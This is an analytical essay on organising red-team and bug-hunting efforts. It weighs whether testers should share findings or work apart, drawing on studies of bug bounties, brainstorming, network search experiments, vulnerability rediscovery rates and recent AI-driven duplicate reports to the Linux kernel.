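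The slogan claims both that more people find more bugs and that people find more when they can see each other's work. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) tested the first claim by studying 35 programmes on HackerOne, a website through which organisations pay outsiders, often called bug hunters, to report security flaws.

The number of rewarded flaws grew in proportion to the number of hunters raised to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many hunters as another had about 2.1 times as many rewarded flaws. For a single hunter in a single programme, the chance of a kth find was proportional to k to the power −1.85, so a second find was about 28% as likely as a first, and a tenth less than 2% as likely. Hunters' total rewards rose as k to the power 1.40, too slowly to make up for the falling chances. When new programmes opened, the existing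 ones received fewer reports.

Maillart and colleagues infer that each bug hunter's skills and habits of thought expose only some flaws, and that the hunter eventually runs out of new ones to find. They advise organisers to recruit people new to a programme rather than try harder to keep those who have already done well.

That advice is plausible, but the figures are weaker evidence for it than they seem. The researchers compared different programmes, and one with more flaws to find may attract more hunters. A hunter may also stop after two finds because another company pays better, rather than because she has run out of ideas. The data cover only rewarded reports, so they don't show how many duplicates the larger crowds produced.

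The study also provides little evidence on the second claim, because the researchers did not measure how much of each other's work the hunters could see. It gives organisers a reason to recruit, but it does not compare hiring ten new testers with spending the same money on a good shared record for the existing ones. Advocates of sharing can argue that a tester who has run out of her own ideas would gain most from seeing a colleague's. New recruits might gain less, because reading everyone's findings before they start may take away some of the freshness that made them worth recruiting.

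### How much sharing has to gain

Four independent testers who each have a 0.30 chance of finding a failure have a 0.76 chance between them, and sharing has to make up for any independence it costs them. Suppose that sharing makes them act as a single searcher half the time, and that they search independently the other half. If each now has a chance p, the group's probability is

P(found) = ½ × p + ½ × [1 − (1 − p)⁴]

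To bring the group's chance of finding a failure back to 0.76, p has to be about 0.56, so sharing must nearly double each tester's chance. The required p falls to 0.41 if the testers act as one only a quarter of the time, and rises to 0.68 if they do so three-quarters of the time.

The required gain also depends on how hard the failure is to find. The table assumes that the testers act as a single tester half the time.

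| Each tester's chance when working apart | Chance that at least one of four finds it | Chance each needs when sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.016 |
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Sharing findings is unlikely to be worthwhile for easy failures. If a tester misses a failure two times in five, sharing would have to reduce that to one time in twenty, and four testers working separately would almost certainly have found the failure anyway. If each tester has only a 1% chance of finding a failure, an increase of less than one percentage point is enough. Sharing could easily produce that increase when the failure is a variant of a known flaw, because a tester who knows what the mistake looks like and where programmers tend to make it has a far better chance of finding it than one who starts from nothing.

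Sharing findings can be worthwhile when failures take several steps, even if no tester becomes more skilful. In the earlier example, suppose that testers who share findings have a 50% chance each day of all four doing the same thing. They then have a 16% chance of completing a two-step failure, about the same as if they had worked apart. Their chance of completing a three-step failure is 6%, twice that of testers working apart.

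Other people's findings don't help a tester find failures unrelated to anything on the list. If each tester's chance of finding such a failure stays at 0.30 and the four act as a single tester half the time, the group's chance of finding it falls from 0.76 to 0.53.

Most systems probably have failures of both kinds. Suppose that 50 failures are unrelated to the others, and each tester has a 0.30 chance of finding each one. Another 50 are variants, which each tester has a 0.05 chance of finding alone and a 0.30 chance of finding with the list. Separated testers find about 38 unrelated failures and 9 variants, or 47 in all. Testers who share their results find 26 or 27 of each kind, or about 53 in all. Sharing therefore raises the total, but the group finds 11 or 12 fewer unrelated failures. An organiser who most fears an unfamiliar kind of failure might reasonably keep the testers separate,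 even though they would find fewer failures overall.

These calculations use a tester's chance of discovering a failure, not of reproducing one from the list. The warning from Yaman and colleagues applies here, since copying can raise every tester's tally without increasing the group's coverage. An organiser who sees individual success rates double after opening the list therefore can't conclude that sharing has done more good than harm.

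### Imitation and rewards

Critics of sharing object that visible successes attract imitators. In the totem game, players who looked at a teammate's work chose the highest scorer more than 60% of the time, and players in groups tried fewer different combinations than those who played alone. Google's researchers report that different professionals increasingly find the same flaw, and suggest that this is partly because they get similar ideas from reading the same published research. One attacker whom Inie and colleagues interviewed compared his online circle to improvised theatre, in which people "mess around with the same idea over and over".

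Advocates of sharing reply that a visible record also shows testers what not to repeat. Without it, a tester can't deliberately avoid her colleagues' discoveries. But she will use the record to avoid repetition only if she gains by doing so. Players in the totem game earned money for their own inventions and their own best totem, even if a teammate had made them first, so they had a financial incentive to copy.

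Rewards for repeating a known failure therefore have to be very small or, better, zero. Suppose a tester can spend an hour producing 12 reworded versions of a listed attack, or exploring an untouched area with a one-in-five chance of finding a new failure. If the organiser pays for rewordings, a new failure must earn more than 60 times as much as each rewording for exploration to pay better on average. At DEF CON, the larger bounty was only ten times the smaller one, and testers still submitted large numbers of jailbreaks. Refusing to pay for repeats works only if the organiser merges findings by cause instead of removing only identical texts.

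Paying only the first person to report a flaw can discourage repeats. Maillart and colleagues describe a proposed auction of this kind, in which the reward also rises until somebody claims it. But this rule gives a tester who has found the first step of a two-step failure a reason to keep quiet until she has found the second. She will read the shared record without adding to it, and the group will lose the partial discoveries that made sharing attractive. To prevent this, an organiser could divide the reward among everyone whose entries led to the failure.

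Testers also need some reward for recording dead ends, because these records help their colleagues but earn nothing under a scheme that pays only for failures found. If nobody records dead ends, an area that three people have searched without success looks the same on the board as one that nobody has tried.

Even with the right rewards, some testers will be unable to switch to untested areas. Google's researchers note that becoming expert in a new part of a complex system takes considerable time, and Maillart and colleagues observe that some bug hunters specialise in one company's products or one type of flaw. A privacy lawyer may see on a board that nobody has tested the chemistry questions, but she lacks the expertise to test them.

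## The case for working apart first and sharing later

An organiser can keep testers apart at first and let them share later. This staged sharing tries to combine the wide search of separated testers with the chance to build on each other's findings. Banerjee's model of herding suggests a similar arrangement, since the people in it might agree to hide earlier choices from only the first few to choose.

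Researchers have tested working apart before sharing mainly on people who invent things or solve puzzles. They score a group by its best answer, its average answer or the number of different answers it produces. Only the last score directly measures coverage. A new failure adds to coverage even if it is less impressive than a colleague's, and a repeat adds nothing, so a group can improve its best and average answers while producing fewer different ones.

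### Procedures with a private first stage

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the *Delphi method* in the 1950s to collect forecasts from experts. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone. A coordinator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, and the experts may revise their own in the next round. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior person's reputation to sway the rest.

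Delphi produces an estimate, so it is naturally judged by the accuracy of the group's average or median answer. The experiments on murders and calories worked in much the same way, and their limits apply here too. Delphi panellists' answers usually become more similar, which an organiser seeking coverage would want to avoid.

*Heuristic evaluation* is closer to red teaming. Several people inspect a user interface, such as a set of screens or a telephone menu, and note problems its users are likely to have. They work from a short list of principles, such as "prevent errors". In *Heuristic evaluation of user interfaces*, Nielsen and Molich (1990) tried this on four interfaces with non-specialists.

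| Interface | Evaluators | Known problems | Average share that one evaluator found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teledata, an information service on screen | 37 students | 52 | 51% |
| Mantel, an invented telephone directory | 77 magazine readers | 30 | 38% |
| Savings, a bank's telephone menu | 34 students | 48 | 26% |
| Transport, a bus company's telephone menu | The same 34 students | 34 | 20% |

Nielsen and Molich drew thousands of random groups from these evaluators by computer and counted a problem as found if at least one member had reported it. The number of problems found rose steeply up to about five evaluators and then flattened, with little gain beyond ten. In general, Nielsen and Molich expect five people to find about two-thirds of the problems.

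This score is close to coverage, but the list of known problems combined the researchers' own with those the evaluators added, so it omits any that everybody missed. If all the problems in each interface had been equally easy to find, the independence formula would give groups of five an average of 83%. The actual average, two-thirds, was lower because some problems were much harder to find than others. Almost everyone (95%) noticed that Mantel erased the number the user had typed, but only 12% noticed that Transport arranged some information by the company's internal departments instead of by bus number.

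One excellent evaluator working alone would not have matched the pooled results. Weak evaluators sometimes found problems that strong ones overlooked, and students who did well evaluating one telephone menu did only somewhat better than others on the second. In *How to Conduct a Heuristic Evaluation*, Nielsen reports that different people also found different problems in many later projects.

However, these evaluators never worked together, so the experiments can't show whether doing so would have narrowed what they found. Nielsen and Molich advise evaluators to write their reports before comparing them, because people who start together may all approach the interface in the same way. They present this as likely but don't claim to have tested it.

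In the second stage of heuristic evaluation, evaluators only merge their lists, though they may also talk a colleague out of a false alarm, which usually comes from one person. They don't search the interface again using the pooled list. Heuristic evaluation therefore gives an organiser a reason to use several separate searchers, but it provides little evidence about what they would gain from a second search.

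### Why brainstorming groups produce fewer ideas

*Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 experiments that compared brainstorming groups with people working alone. In 18 of them, groups produced fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone, whose ideas the experimenters pooled after removing repeats. The other four, all with groups of two, found no difference. The experiments tested claims like that of Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming and wrote in 1957 that the average person thinks up twice as many ideas in a group as alone.

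People working apart can produce many more different ideas than the same number working together. In Diehl and Stroebe's first experiment, German schoolboys had 15 minutes to suggest ways of improving relations with foreign workers. When the boys expected to be assessed individually, groups of four produced an average of 32 different ideas, while sets of four boys working alone produced 84. When they expected the experimenters to assess only the pooled result, the averages were 24 and 65.

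These scores count different answers, so they seem to support keeping testers apart. But people around a table have to take turns speaking, while testers typing into a shared log do not. Diehl and Stroebe separated the effect of waiting to speak from the effect of hearing others in their fourth experiment, in which 60 students suggested ways to reduce unemployment. Some sat in separate rooms with a panel of lights that showed when another member was speaking. The arrangements differed in whether these students had to wait until the others were silent or could ignore the lights, and in whether they could hear the others through earphones.

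| Arrangement | Had to wait to speak | Heard the others | Different ideas per four people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One room | Yes | Yes | 56 |
| Separate rooms, lights and earphones | Yes | Yes | 38 |
| Separate rooms, lights only | Yes | No | 46 |
| Separate rooms, lights they could ignore | No | No | 103 |
| Separate rooms, no lights | No | No | 106 |

Waiting cut output by about half, whereas hearing other people's ideas made no significant difference. A review of earlier studies by Mullen, Johnson and Salas (1991), also titled *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, found that groups lost more when members spoke their ideas into a tape recorder than when they wrote them down, which fits this explanation. The poor results of brainstorming groups are therefore weak evidence against sharing a written list of findings.

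The fourth experiment doesn't show that such a list is harmless either. People who heard each other produced about a sixth fewer ideas than those who waited in silence. A loss of that size would matter to a red-team organiser, but each arrangement had only three groups of four, too few to tell whether the loss is real. Nobody in the experiment could both hear the others and speak at will, which is the condition closest to a shared log. *Why brainstorming in groups impairs creativity* examines that condition and tests predictions about when other people's ideas can stimulate new ones if nobody has to wait.

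In another of Diehl and Stroebe's experiments, all 36 students worked alone, but some believed that judges were listening behind a mirror or that fellow students would later watch a recording. Those who did produced about 26 ideas per topic, compared with 47 for students who expected no such audience. Testers working privately may also hold back if they know that colleagues will later read their rough notes.

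Removing names from the shared list, as the Delphi method does, might help, because in a third experiment the prospect of an audience reduced output only among people who expected to be assessed individually. But the schoolboys produced more when they expected to be assessed personally, so an organiser who removes names may still want to credit each tester privately.

### Ten minutes alone, then twenty together

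Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, compared group work with what they call a *hybrid* structure, in which people work alone before joining a group. They asked 44 students from a product design course to invent sports equipment and household products that other students might buy. In one session, the students worked in groups of four for 30 minutes. In the other, they worked alone for ten minutes and then in groups of four for twenty. Every student took part in both sessions, with a different task in each.

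Hybrid groups produced 28 ideas on average, and teams produced 12. A panel of 41 business students rated each idea's commercial value from 1 to 10, and 88 potential customers rated how likely they were to buy the product. The five best ideas from each hybrid group averaged 6.0 for commercial value and 6.2 for purchase likelihood, compared with 5.2 and 5.3 for the teams' five best. The hybrid groups' average idea was also rated higher, but by only about a third of a point.

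Girotra and colleagues mainly measured the quality of the best ideas. The number of ideas is closer to a measure of coverage, but they do not report removing repeats, and people who work alone are likely to write down some of the same ideas. But repeats would have to make up 58% of the hybrid groups' ideas to erase the difference in number, which seems unlikely.

No group worked alone for the full 30 minutes, which is a harder problem for advocates of staging. The experiment shows that starting alone is better than working together from the start, but it can't show whether the twenty minutes together added anything. The brainstorming results suggest that four people who never met might have listed even more.

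Girotra and colleagues also measured how closely each idea resembled the one before it. Ideas in teams resembled the previous idea more closely, but those that built on an earlier idea were no better than the others, and in one analysis they were worse. This suggests that passing ideas around a group doesn't improve them. It is weaker evidence against sharing partial discoveries, because a new kind of shoe cover, unlike a totem pole or a two-step attack, doesn't depend on someone else's earlier invention.

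Both kinds of group were poor at recognising their best ideas. When the researchers compared the five ideas each group had chosen, the hybrid groups' lead shrank on customer interest and disappeared on commercial value. A red team that meets to choose which findings to follow up could similarly lose the benefit of a wide search.

The same three researchers had earlier reported the opposite result on best ideas. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Where the Best and Worst Ideas Come From* describes that earlier report, in which teams "significantly outperform[ed]" hybrid groups at producing the best ideas in equal time. The hybrid groups' advantage in quality is therefore less secure than their advantage in quantity, which agrees with decades of other experiments.

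### Contact at intervals

Testers can alternate between private and joint work instead of switching once from one to the other. *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, 2018) compared people who alternated with people in constant contact and people with no contact.

Their participants worked in groups of three on the *travelling salesperson problem*, which asks for the shortest route that visits every city on a map and returns to the start. Each map had 25 cities, and each person had 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds to submit a route. People in constant contact saw their partners' latest routes and distances in every round after the first. Those in intermittent contact saw them only in rounds 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16, and the rest never saw them.

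| Contact | Groups that found the shortest route | Average route | Different routes per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 33% | Better | 21.4 |
| Intermittent | 48% | Better | 27.5 |
| None | 44% | Worse | 30.5 |

Intermittent contact did as well as no contact on the best answer (the gap between 48% and 44% could easily be chance), and both did better than constant contact. Intermittent contact also did as well as constant contact on the average answer, so it seems to combine the advantages of the other two arrangements.

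Bernstein and colleagues explain this by looking at players who had 22 or 23 of the shortest route's 25 legs in place. People in constant contact were this close in 18.5% of rounds but improved from there only 2.9% of the time. People in intermittent contact got this close less often (10.6% of rounds) but improved three times as often (8.9%). Even the leader of a group, who had no better route to copy, gained most in the rounds when she saw her partners' routes after two rounds of separate work. By then, they were more likely to have found a correct leg that she lacked.

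However, groups without contact found the most different answers. A group of three could submit at most 51 routes. Measured against that maximum, repeats made up about 40% of attempts without contact, 46% with intermittent contact and 58% with constant contact. This is the only experiment described here that compares all three policies, and groups without contact did best on the score closest to coverage.

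That score measures how widely people searched, and most of the different routes they found were wrong. A red team's coverage depends on how many of its attempts expose failures, so testers who search a little less widely but more skilfully could still find more failures. Bernstein and colleagues doubt that their result holds for tasks where the number of distinct contributions matters more than their quality, since such tasks may not reward learning from others.

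As in the totem game, the pay may also have encouraged copying. Players earned 50 cents for each round in which they submitted the shortest route, whether they had worked it out or copied it.

In further trials, the computer showed players their own best route so far and let them reload it with one click. They then tried 20% to 29% fewer different routes, and players in all three arrangements found the shortest route almost equally often, in 38% to 39% of trials. People who kept returning to their own best answer brought less variety to the rounds in which they met. A tester with a file of prompts that have worked before can easily keep returning to them too, so time apart may help little unless she uses it to try something new.

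### Who sees whose work

An organiser can also slow the spread of findings by limiting each tester's contacts. If testers form a chain and each sees only her neighbours' work, a discovery takes several steps to reach everyone, and the testers farthest from it continue their own searches in the meantime.

In 2007, David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated groups of searchers who could adopt a neighbour's solution or keep looking for a better one. As Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) recount in *Facts and Figuring*, groups with short paths between members soon agreed on a fairly good solution and were ahead at first. Groups in which solutions spread more slowly kept exploring for longer and eventually settled on better ones. Lazer and Friedman scored the groups on the average quality of their members' solutions, not on how many different solutions they found.

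Sharing findings slowly helps only when a problem is what researchers call *rugged*, meaning that some solutions can't be improved by small changes but are still worse than the best one. Solving such a problem is like looking for the highest peak in a mountain range in fog. A walker who always goes uphill may end up on a minor hill, and if everyone has followed her there, nobody finds the peak. If there is only one hill, every walker reaches the top, and sharing directions gets them there sooner.

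Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012) put human players into networks and reached a different conclusion. Each player searched a map for imaginary oil and earned points for what her wells produced, so this score too reflects the average answer. Well-connected groups did better and explored more, whereas the simulated ones had explored less.

Shore and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagree less when compared on *clustering*, the extent to which a person's contacts are also in contact with each other. A network can have short paths without much clustering. In both studies, clustered groups explored less. Someone whose contacts all copy each other sees the same solution from all of them and may mistake this for independent support, much as Carla did when she followed Ana and Ben.

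The effect of sharing quickly also depends on the task. In the simulation, searchers could get stuck on many decent solutions, and they had a long time to avoid doing so. On the oil map, a good well could show other players roughly where to drill next, so fast news guided their search rather than ending it.

Shore and colleagues tested clustering directly by giving networks of 16 people 25 minutes to work out who would carry out an imaginary terrorist attack, on what target, where and when. Players could look up a new clue once a minute, pass clues to their contacts, record their theories and read their contacts' theories. They earned money for every minute they had a correct answer on record. The analysis covers 51 runs with 352 people.

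The most informative comparison is between two networks with nearly the same number of links. In the clustered network, which the researchers call *caveman*, people belonged to four tight groups of four with a few links between them. In the other, the researchers moved some of the links to create shortcuts across the network. They also tested a ring, in which each person had only two contacts, who were not linked to each other.

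| Estimates for a group's first run | Caveman | Shortcuts | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clues found, including repeats | 267 | 274 | 313 |
| Times the group found each clue | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Different theories recorded | 35 | 41 | 41 |
| Group's pay per minute | $3.92 | $3.56 | $3.26 |

Shore and colleagues conclude that clustering encourages people to search for facts but discourages them from searching for solutions. People who could see what their contacts knew duplicated less work, but they also copied more theories, including wrong ones. One clustered network earned the most on this task, but a second, arranged as a hierarchy, did not clearly earn more than the network with shortcuts.

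Pay measures correct answers, averaged over people and time, and the number of theories measures how many different answers people gave. The evidence on clues is more about how much people's finds overlapped than about how many different clues each group found. Dividing the first row of the table by the second gives about 67 different clues for the caveman network, 65 for the one with shortcuts and 66 for the ring. Clustering saved effort, but the groups found about the same number of different clues. Since each puzzle had only 69 to 83 clues, most groups may have had few left to find, and a larger puzzle might have shown a difference.

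Shore and colleagues recommend that people who want to search widely share raw information but keep their working theories to themselves. A red team's distinct failures resemble the clues in this game, because a group needs to find each one only once, and testers' hunches about where a system is weak resemble the players' theories.

That advice conflicts with two earlier arguments for sharing more. Testers' hunches can redirect a group that is searching the wrong area, and their explanations help colleagues build on a finding. The advice is also hard to follow, because a successful prompt reveals much of the thinking behind it. As a compromise, testers can keep their hunches private while they choose where to start, then share their explanations once each has explored her own hunches.

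### What a private start can preserve

None of these experiments counted the distinct failures found with staged sharing, but the earlier example of 50 unrelated failures and 50 variants suggests what it might do. In that example, testers who worked apart found more of the unrelated failures, while testers who shared throughout found more of the variants.

Suppose instead that the four testers work apart for the first half of the exercise and share during the second. Each tester's 0.30 chance of finding a given unrelated failure over the whole exercise is equivalent to about 0.16 in each half. In the first half, the four find 25 or 26 unrelated failures and about 5 variants. If sharing then has the same effects as in the earlier example, they finish with about 34 unrelated failures and 20 variants.

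| Policy | Unrelated failures | Variants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apart throughout | 38 | 9 | 47 |
| Apart, then sharing | 34 | 20 | 54 |
| Sharing throughout | 26–27 | 26–27 | 53 |

The totals for the last two policies are too close to rank, given how rough the assumptions are. Staging mainly changes which failures the group finds. It keeps most of the unrelated failures that separated testers would find and gains more than half of the extra variants that sharing makes possible. An organiser who worries about unfamiliar failures but doesn't want to neglect variants of known ones might prefer staging.

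The benefit depends on there being variants to find. If all 100 failures were unrelated, testers would find 67 or 68 with staging and 76 working separately. The benefit also depends on whether testers can change direction when they see the list, which may be hard for people who have fixed on one example.

Whatever the mix of failures, having testers work alone first also gives the organiser independent lists for a capture-recapture estimate of the total number of failures, as long as she saves the lists before sharing them with the group.

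## How often testers find the same flaw without seeing each other's work

Organisers who keep testers apart, throughout an exercise or only at the start, hope to make their searches independent. Separation doesn't achieve this if testers who never see each other's findings still find much the same flaws. Software developers have useful records of how often this happens, because many accept reports of security flaws from strangers and note when two people report the same one.

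Researchers usually measure this overlap with a rediscovery rate, the share of known flaws that more than one person found. Their estimates range from under 1% to 40%.

### Duplicates in browser and phone records

For *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris collected records of 2,679 flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone operating system Android and the encryption software OpenSSL. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it. They kept only flaws of high or critical severity, except in OpenSSL, where they also included medium ones.

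| Software | Period | Flaws | Flaws that more than one party reported | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These figures are revised from a first version, published in July 2017, in which the rates for Chrome and Firefox were about three percentage points higher. For Chrome, the researchers had relied on the label "duplicate" in the public bug database of Chromium, the open-source project that supplies most of Chrome's code. Later that month, in *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) explained that many of those duplicates came from ClusterFuzz, Google's automated fuzzing system, which files its own reports, and that others came from one person reporting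 the same flaw more than once. A first recount put Chrome's rate at 6% to 9%, and a fuller check by hand produced the 10.8%.

Herr and Schneier also withdrew a claim about the US National Security Agency. The first version suggested that up to a third of the previously unknown flaws attackers used each year might be rediscoveries of flaws the US government had kept secret. They accepted that this was at best a thought experiment, since public sources don't show which flaws an intelligence agency would want.

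Even after the revision, a flaw counts as rediscovered if ClusterFuzz and an outside hunter both find it, or if two people find it with the same fuzzer. This definition suits Herr and colleagues because they want to know how likely an attacker is to find a known flaw, and an attacker can run the same fuzzer. It is less useful to a red-team organiser, because testers who run the same program don't search independently.

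Rediscoveries also cluster on particular flaws. About 20% of Chrome's rediscovered flaws had two or more duplicates, as did about 30% of Firefox's and Android's, and one flaw had 11. If hunters worked independently and every flaw were equally easy to find, the number of reports per flaw would follow a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent rare events. At the rediscovery rates in the table, only about 7% of Chrome's rediscovered flaws would then have two or more duplicates, as would 10% of Firefox's and 15% of Android's. Some flaws must have attracted far more finders than others, whether because they were easier to find, paid better, stayed open longer or were talked about.

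Publicity probably contributed to Android's high rate. In 2015, the security company Zimperium publicised flaws in Stagefright, the part of Android that handles media files. One of them let an attacker take over a phone by sending it a message. Several of the Android duplicates concern related flaws. Hunters who searched Stagefright after reading the news may not have seen each other's reports, but they had all learned where to look from the same source.

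### A private stock of flaws

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) covering 2002 to 2016. Its owners, whom they call BUSBY, had kept the flaws secret. Ablon and Bogart checked how many of those flaws other people had since found and made public.

In the median year, the figure was 5.76% of the stock. Over 90 days it was 0.87%, and over the full 14 years it was 40%. Ablon and Bogart suggest that the yearly rate is low because private researchers and people who plan to publish look for different flaws and use different methods. Fuzzing, for instance, often turns up different flaws from reading code. If they are right, BUSBY's findings differed from other people's mainly because of how its researchers searched, and secrecy alone would not have kept them different.

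In a blog post, Hanno Böck objected that nobody could calculate the chance of rediscovery from these data. If a rival finds one of BUSBY's flaws and also keeps it secret, the data don't show it, so the researchers would have needed to see the flaws everyone else was keeping secret too. The objection is sound, and it means 5.76% is a minimum. The organiser of a red-team exercise can measure rediscovery more easily because she receives every tester's report.

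### Whether rediscoveries cluster in time

The largest and most recent of these studies is *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023). Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues gathered 25,358 valid reports about Chromium from 2008 to 2022 and 6,066 about Firefox from 2012 to 2022, at all levels of severity. They removed repeats by the same person, then compared flaws in stable releases, which the public uses, with flaws in development releases, which mostly testers and bug hunters use.

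| Release | Flaws rediscovered | Outside reporters | Average days until repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium, stable | 8.63% | 1,297 | 81 |
| Chromium, development | 4.26% | 198 | 12 |
| Firefox, stable | 9.27% | 413 | 74 |
| Firefox, development | 12.37% | 285 | 103 |

Flaws in Chromium's development releases had the lowest rediscovery rate, but far fewer people were looking for them, and they had much less time. Dividing each rate by the days until repair roughly corrects for time, and by that measure people rediscovered Chromium's development flaws about three times as fast as its stable ones. In Firefox the two speeds were nearly equal, although the stable releases had 45% more outside reporters. Atefi and colleagues conclude that flaws are easier to find in development releases, and that hunters and staff remove many of the easy ones before the public gets the software.

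They also found that the chance of rediscovery fell quickly after the first report. Among flaws that nobody had yet repaired, it was roughly proportional to t^−0.70 in Chromium and t^−0.61 in Firefox, where t is the number of days since the first report. By those curves, rediscovery is about one-eleventh as likely on day 30 as on day 1 in Chromium, and about one-eighth as likely in Firefox. The chance levels off after the first weeks, and a flaw that nobody has found again by then may not be rediscovered for a long time.

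Herr and colleagues found a similar pattern in Chrome and Android, where more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. But they doubt that most were simultaneous. In Android, only 20 of the 77 rediscovered flaws were reported again in the same month.

Atefi and colleagues attribute the clustering to a limited pool of flaws that are quick and easy to find. They considered whether hunters were saving up flaws from development releases to claim a larger reward after the stable release, but found no sign that either company paid more for flaws in stable releases. They did not test another explanation, that people tend to find a flaw soon after programmers introduce it.

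A conference talk or a new tool could also send many hunters to the same code in the same week. Herr and colleagues suggest that Chromium's public database makes hunters aware of similar flaws, which would bring duplicates closer in time to the original report. Clustering in time is evidence that something leads hunters to the same flaws, but easy flaws, shared news and partial copying would explain it about equally well.

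### Whether insiders and outsiders find different flaws

About half of the Chromium reports (13,137) came from inside Google and the rest from outside hunters. Google's own reports most often concerned code that reads or writes beyond the memory set aside for it (32.5% of them), while outsiders most often reported code that keeps using memory after releasing it. In Firefox, both groups most often reported code that reads or writes beyond its memory. But outsiders most often reported flaws in the code that represents a web page's structure, and Mozilla's staff most often reported flaws in a compiler that speeds up the page's scripts.

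The two groups' reports also differed significantly in severity, programming language and the releases affected. In Chromium, 79% of outsiders' reports concerned stable releases, compared with 50% of internal reports. Atefi and colleagues conclude that outside hunters complement internal teams.

Separation is unlikely to be the main reason for this variety, because insiders and outsiders also have different tools, pay and knowledge of the code. Comparing kinds of flaw is also only a rough guide to overlap, since two groups could report the same mix of kinds without finding any of the same flaws.

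Real attackers seem to favour different flaws from those that testers report. Atefi and colleagues could identify only 37 flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox that attackers had used, too few for firm conclusions. But in Firefox, attackers most often targeted a component that outside hunters seldom reported on. If that holds more widely, hunters could often report the same flaws as each other while the flaws attackers want go unreported.

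### Why the estimates differ so much

Much of the spread comes from the length of time a study covers. For the same stock of exploits, Ablon and Bogart's rate rises from under 1% over 90 days to 40% over 14 years. In bug-bounty studies, the interval runs only from the first report of a flaw to its repair, because hardly anyone reports a flaw once a fix is public. Someone connected with OpenSSL told Herr and colleagues that open-source projects may repair a flaw in as little as seven days.

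The measured rate of repeat finds also depends on who can count as the second finder. In the browser studies, it can be anyone who reports to the developer, including the developer's own staff. Ablon and Bogart compared a secretive group with people who publish, and the two groups probably searched in different ways.

Rediscovery rates vary with a flaw's severity, but the pattern differs between datasets. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties for others, gave Herr and colleagues rediscovery rates of 16.9% for its most severe flaws, 28.1% for the next level and 25.8% for the third. In Chromium, people rediscovered critical flaws most often, and low-severity flaws more often than those in between. Atefi and colleagues suggest that high rewards draw hunters to the critical flaws, while many of the minor ones are easy to find.

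Some studies count duplicate reports, and others count flaws reported more than once. Chromium had 3,905 duplicates for 21,453 original reports, or about 18 for every 100, but fewer than 9% of its flaws were reported more than once in either kind of release. Several duplicates can concern one flaw, and the 9% figure excludes nearly half the reports because they don't record which release was affected.

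The records are also patchy. OpenSSL's rate is based on two flaws. Heartbleed isn't one of them, because OpenSSL's list of flaws names only one of the two parties who found it. For the rest of that list, Herr and colleagues took an ampersand between two names to mean independent discovery and the word "and" to mean collaboration. Summaries of an earlier Chrome study by Matthew Finifter and colleagues also differ. CERT/CC gives a rate of 2.25% (15 of 668 flaws), while Herr and colleagues give 4.6%.

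An organiser with four testers can't use any of these figures to estimate how much their findings will overlap. A rate of 10% in a crowd of more than a thousand people means that a second person seldom found a given flaw in the time available. Any two members of that crowd probably found very few of the same flaws. But most of them will have spent little time on the same code, so four testers who spend a week on one chatbot may overlap much more.

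### Daily duplicates on the Linux security list

In March 2026, Willy Tarreau, a longtime Linux kernel maintainer, said the kernel's security team now saw every day "something that never happened before", the same bug reported by two people whose tools might differ only slightly (quoted in Willison, 2026). About two years earlier, the team's private mailing list for security flaws had received two or three reports a week. That rose to about ten a week, with poor AI-generated reports making up the difference, and since January it had been five to ten a day. Most of the new reports were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers.

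Duplicates on a list could go from rare to daily just because more people were searching, even if their searches had become no more alike. Suppose the kernel always has 500 flaws that hunters are equally likely to find, and each stays open for two weeks after the first report. At three reports a week, a new report has about a 1.2% chance of repeating one from the past two weeks, so a duplicate turns up about twice a year. At 50 reports a week, the chance is 18% and nine duplicates arrive every week. That is about 250 times as many duplicates from 17 times as many reports.

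Timing is better evidence that the searches have become alike. On the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page, kernel developers now warn reporters that bugs found with AI surface "simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". In the example above, duplicates would be spread evenly over the fortnight, and only about one in 14 would arrive within a day of the first report. The developers give no counts, but if same-day duplicates are common, something is making hunters find the same bugs at the same time, and the release of a new AI model would be an obvious candidate.

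According to a reply by rgmoore (2026) in *Significant raise of reports*, Tarreau hoped that the flood of reports was "purging a long backlog". If so, duplicates could become more common before they became rarer. If the same 50 reports a week came from a pool of 250 flaws instead of 500, a third of them would be duplicates. As with capture-recapture, however, heavy overlap may only mean that the hunters are running out of flaws that their tools find easily.

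In a May 2026 email that GamingOnLinux quoted, Linus Torvalds complained of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools". Maintainers were spending their time forwarding reports or explaining that somebody had already fixed the bug. He argued that a bug found with AI is hardly a secret, because somebody else has probably found it too, and that handling it on a private list therefore protects nobody and only adds to the duplication.

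The Linux list is a fair test of whether hiding reports makes searches independent, because its reporters couldn't see each other's reports. They still sent the same bugs, so keeping testers separate evidently isn't enough to make their searches independent when they use similar AI tools.

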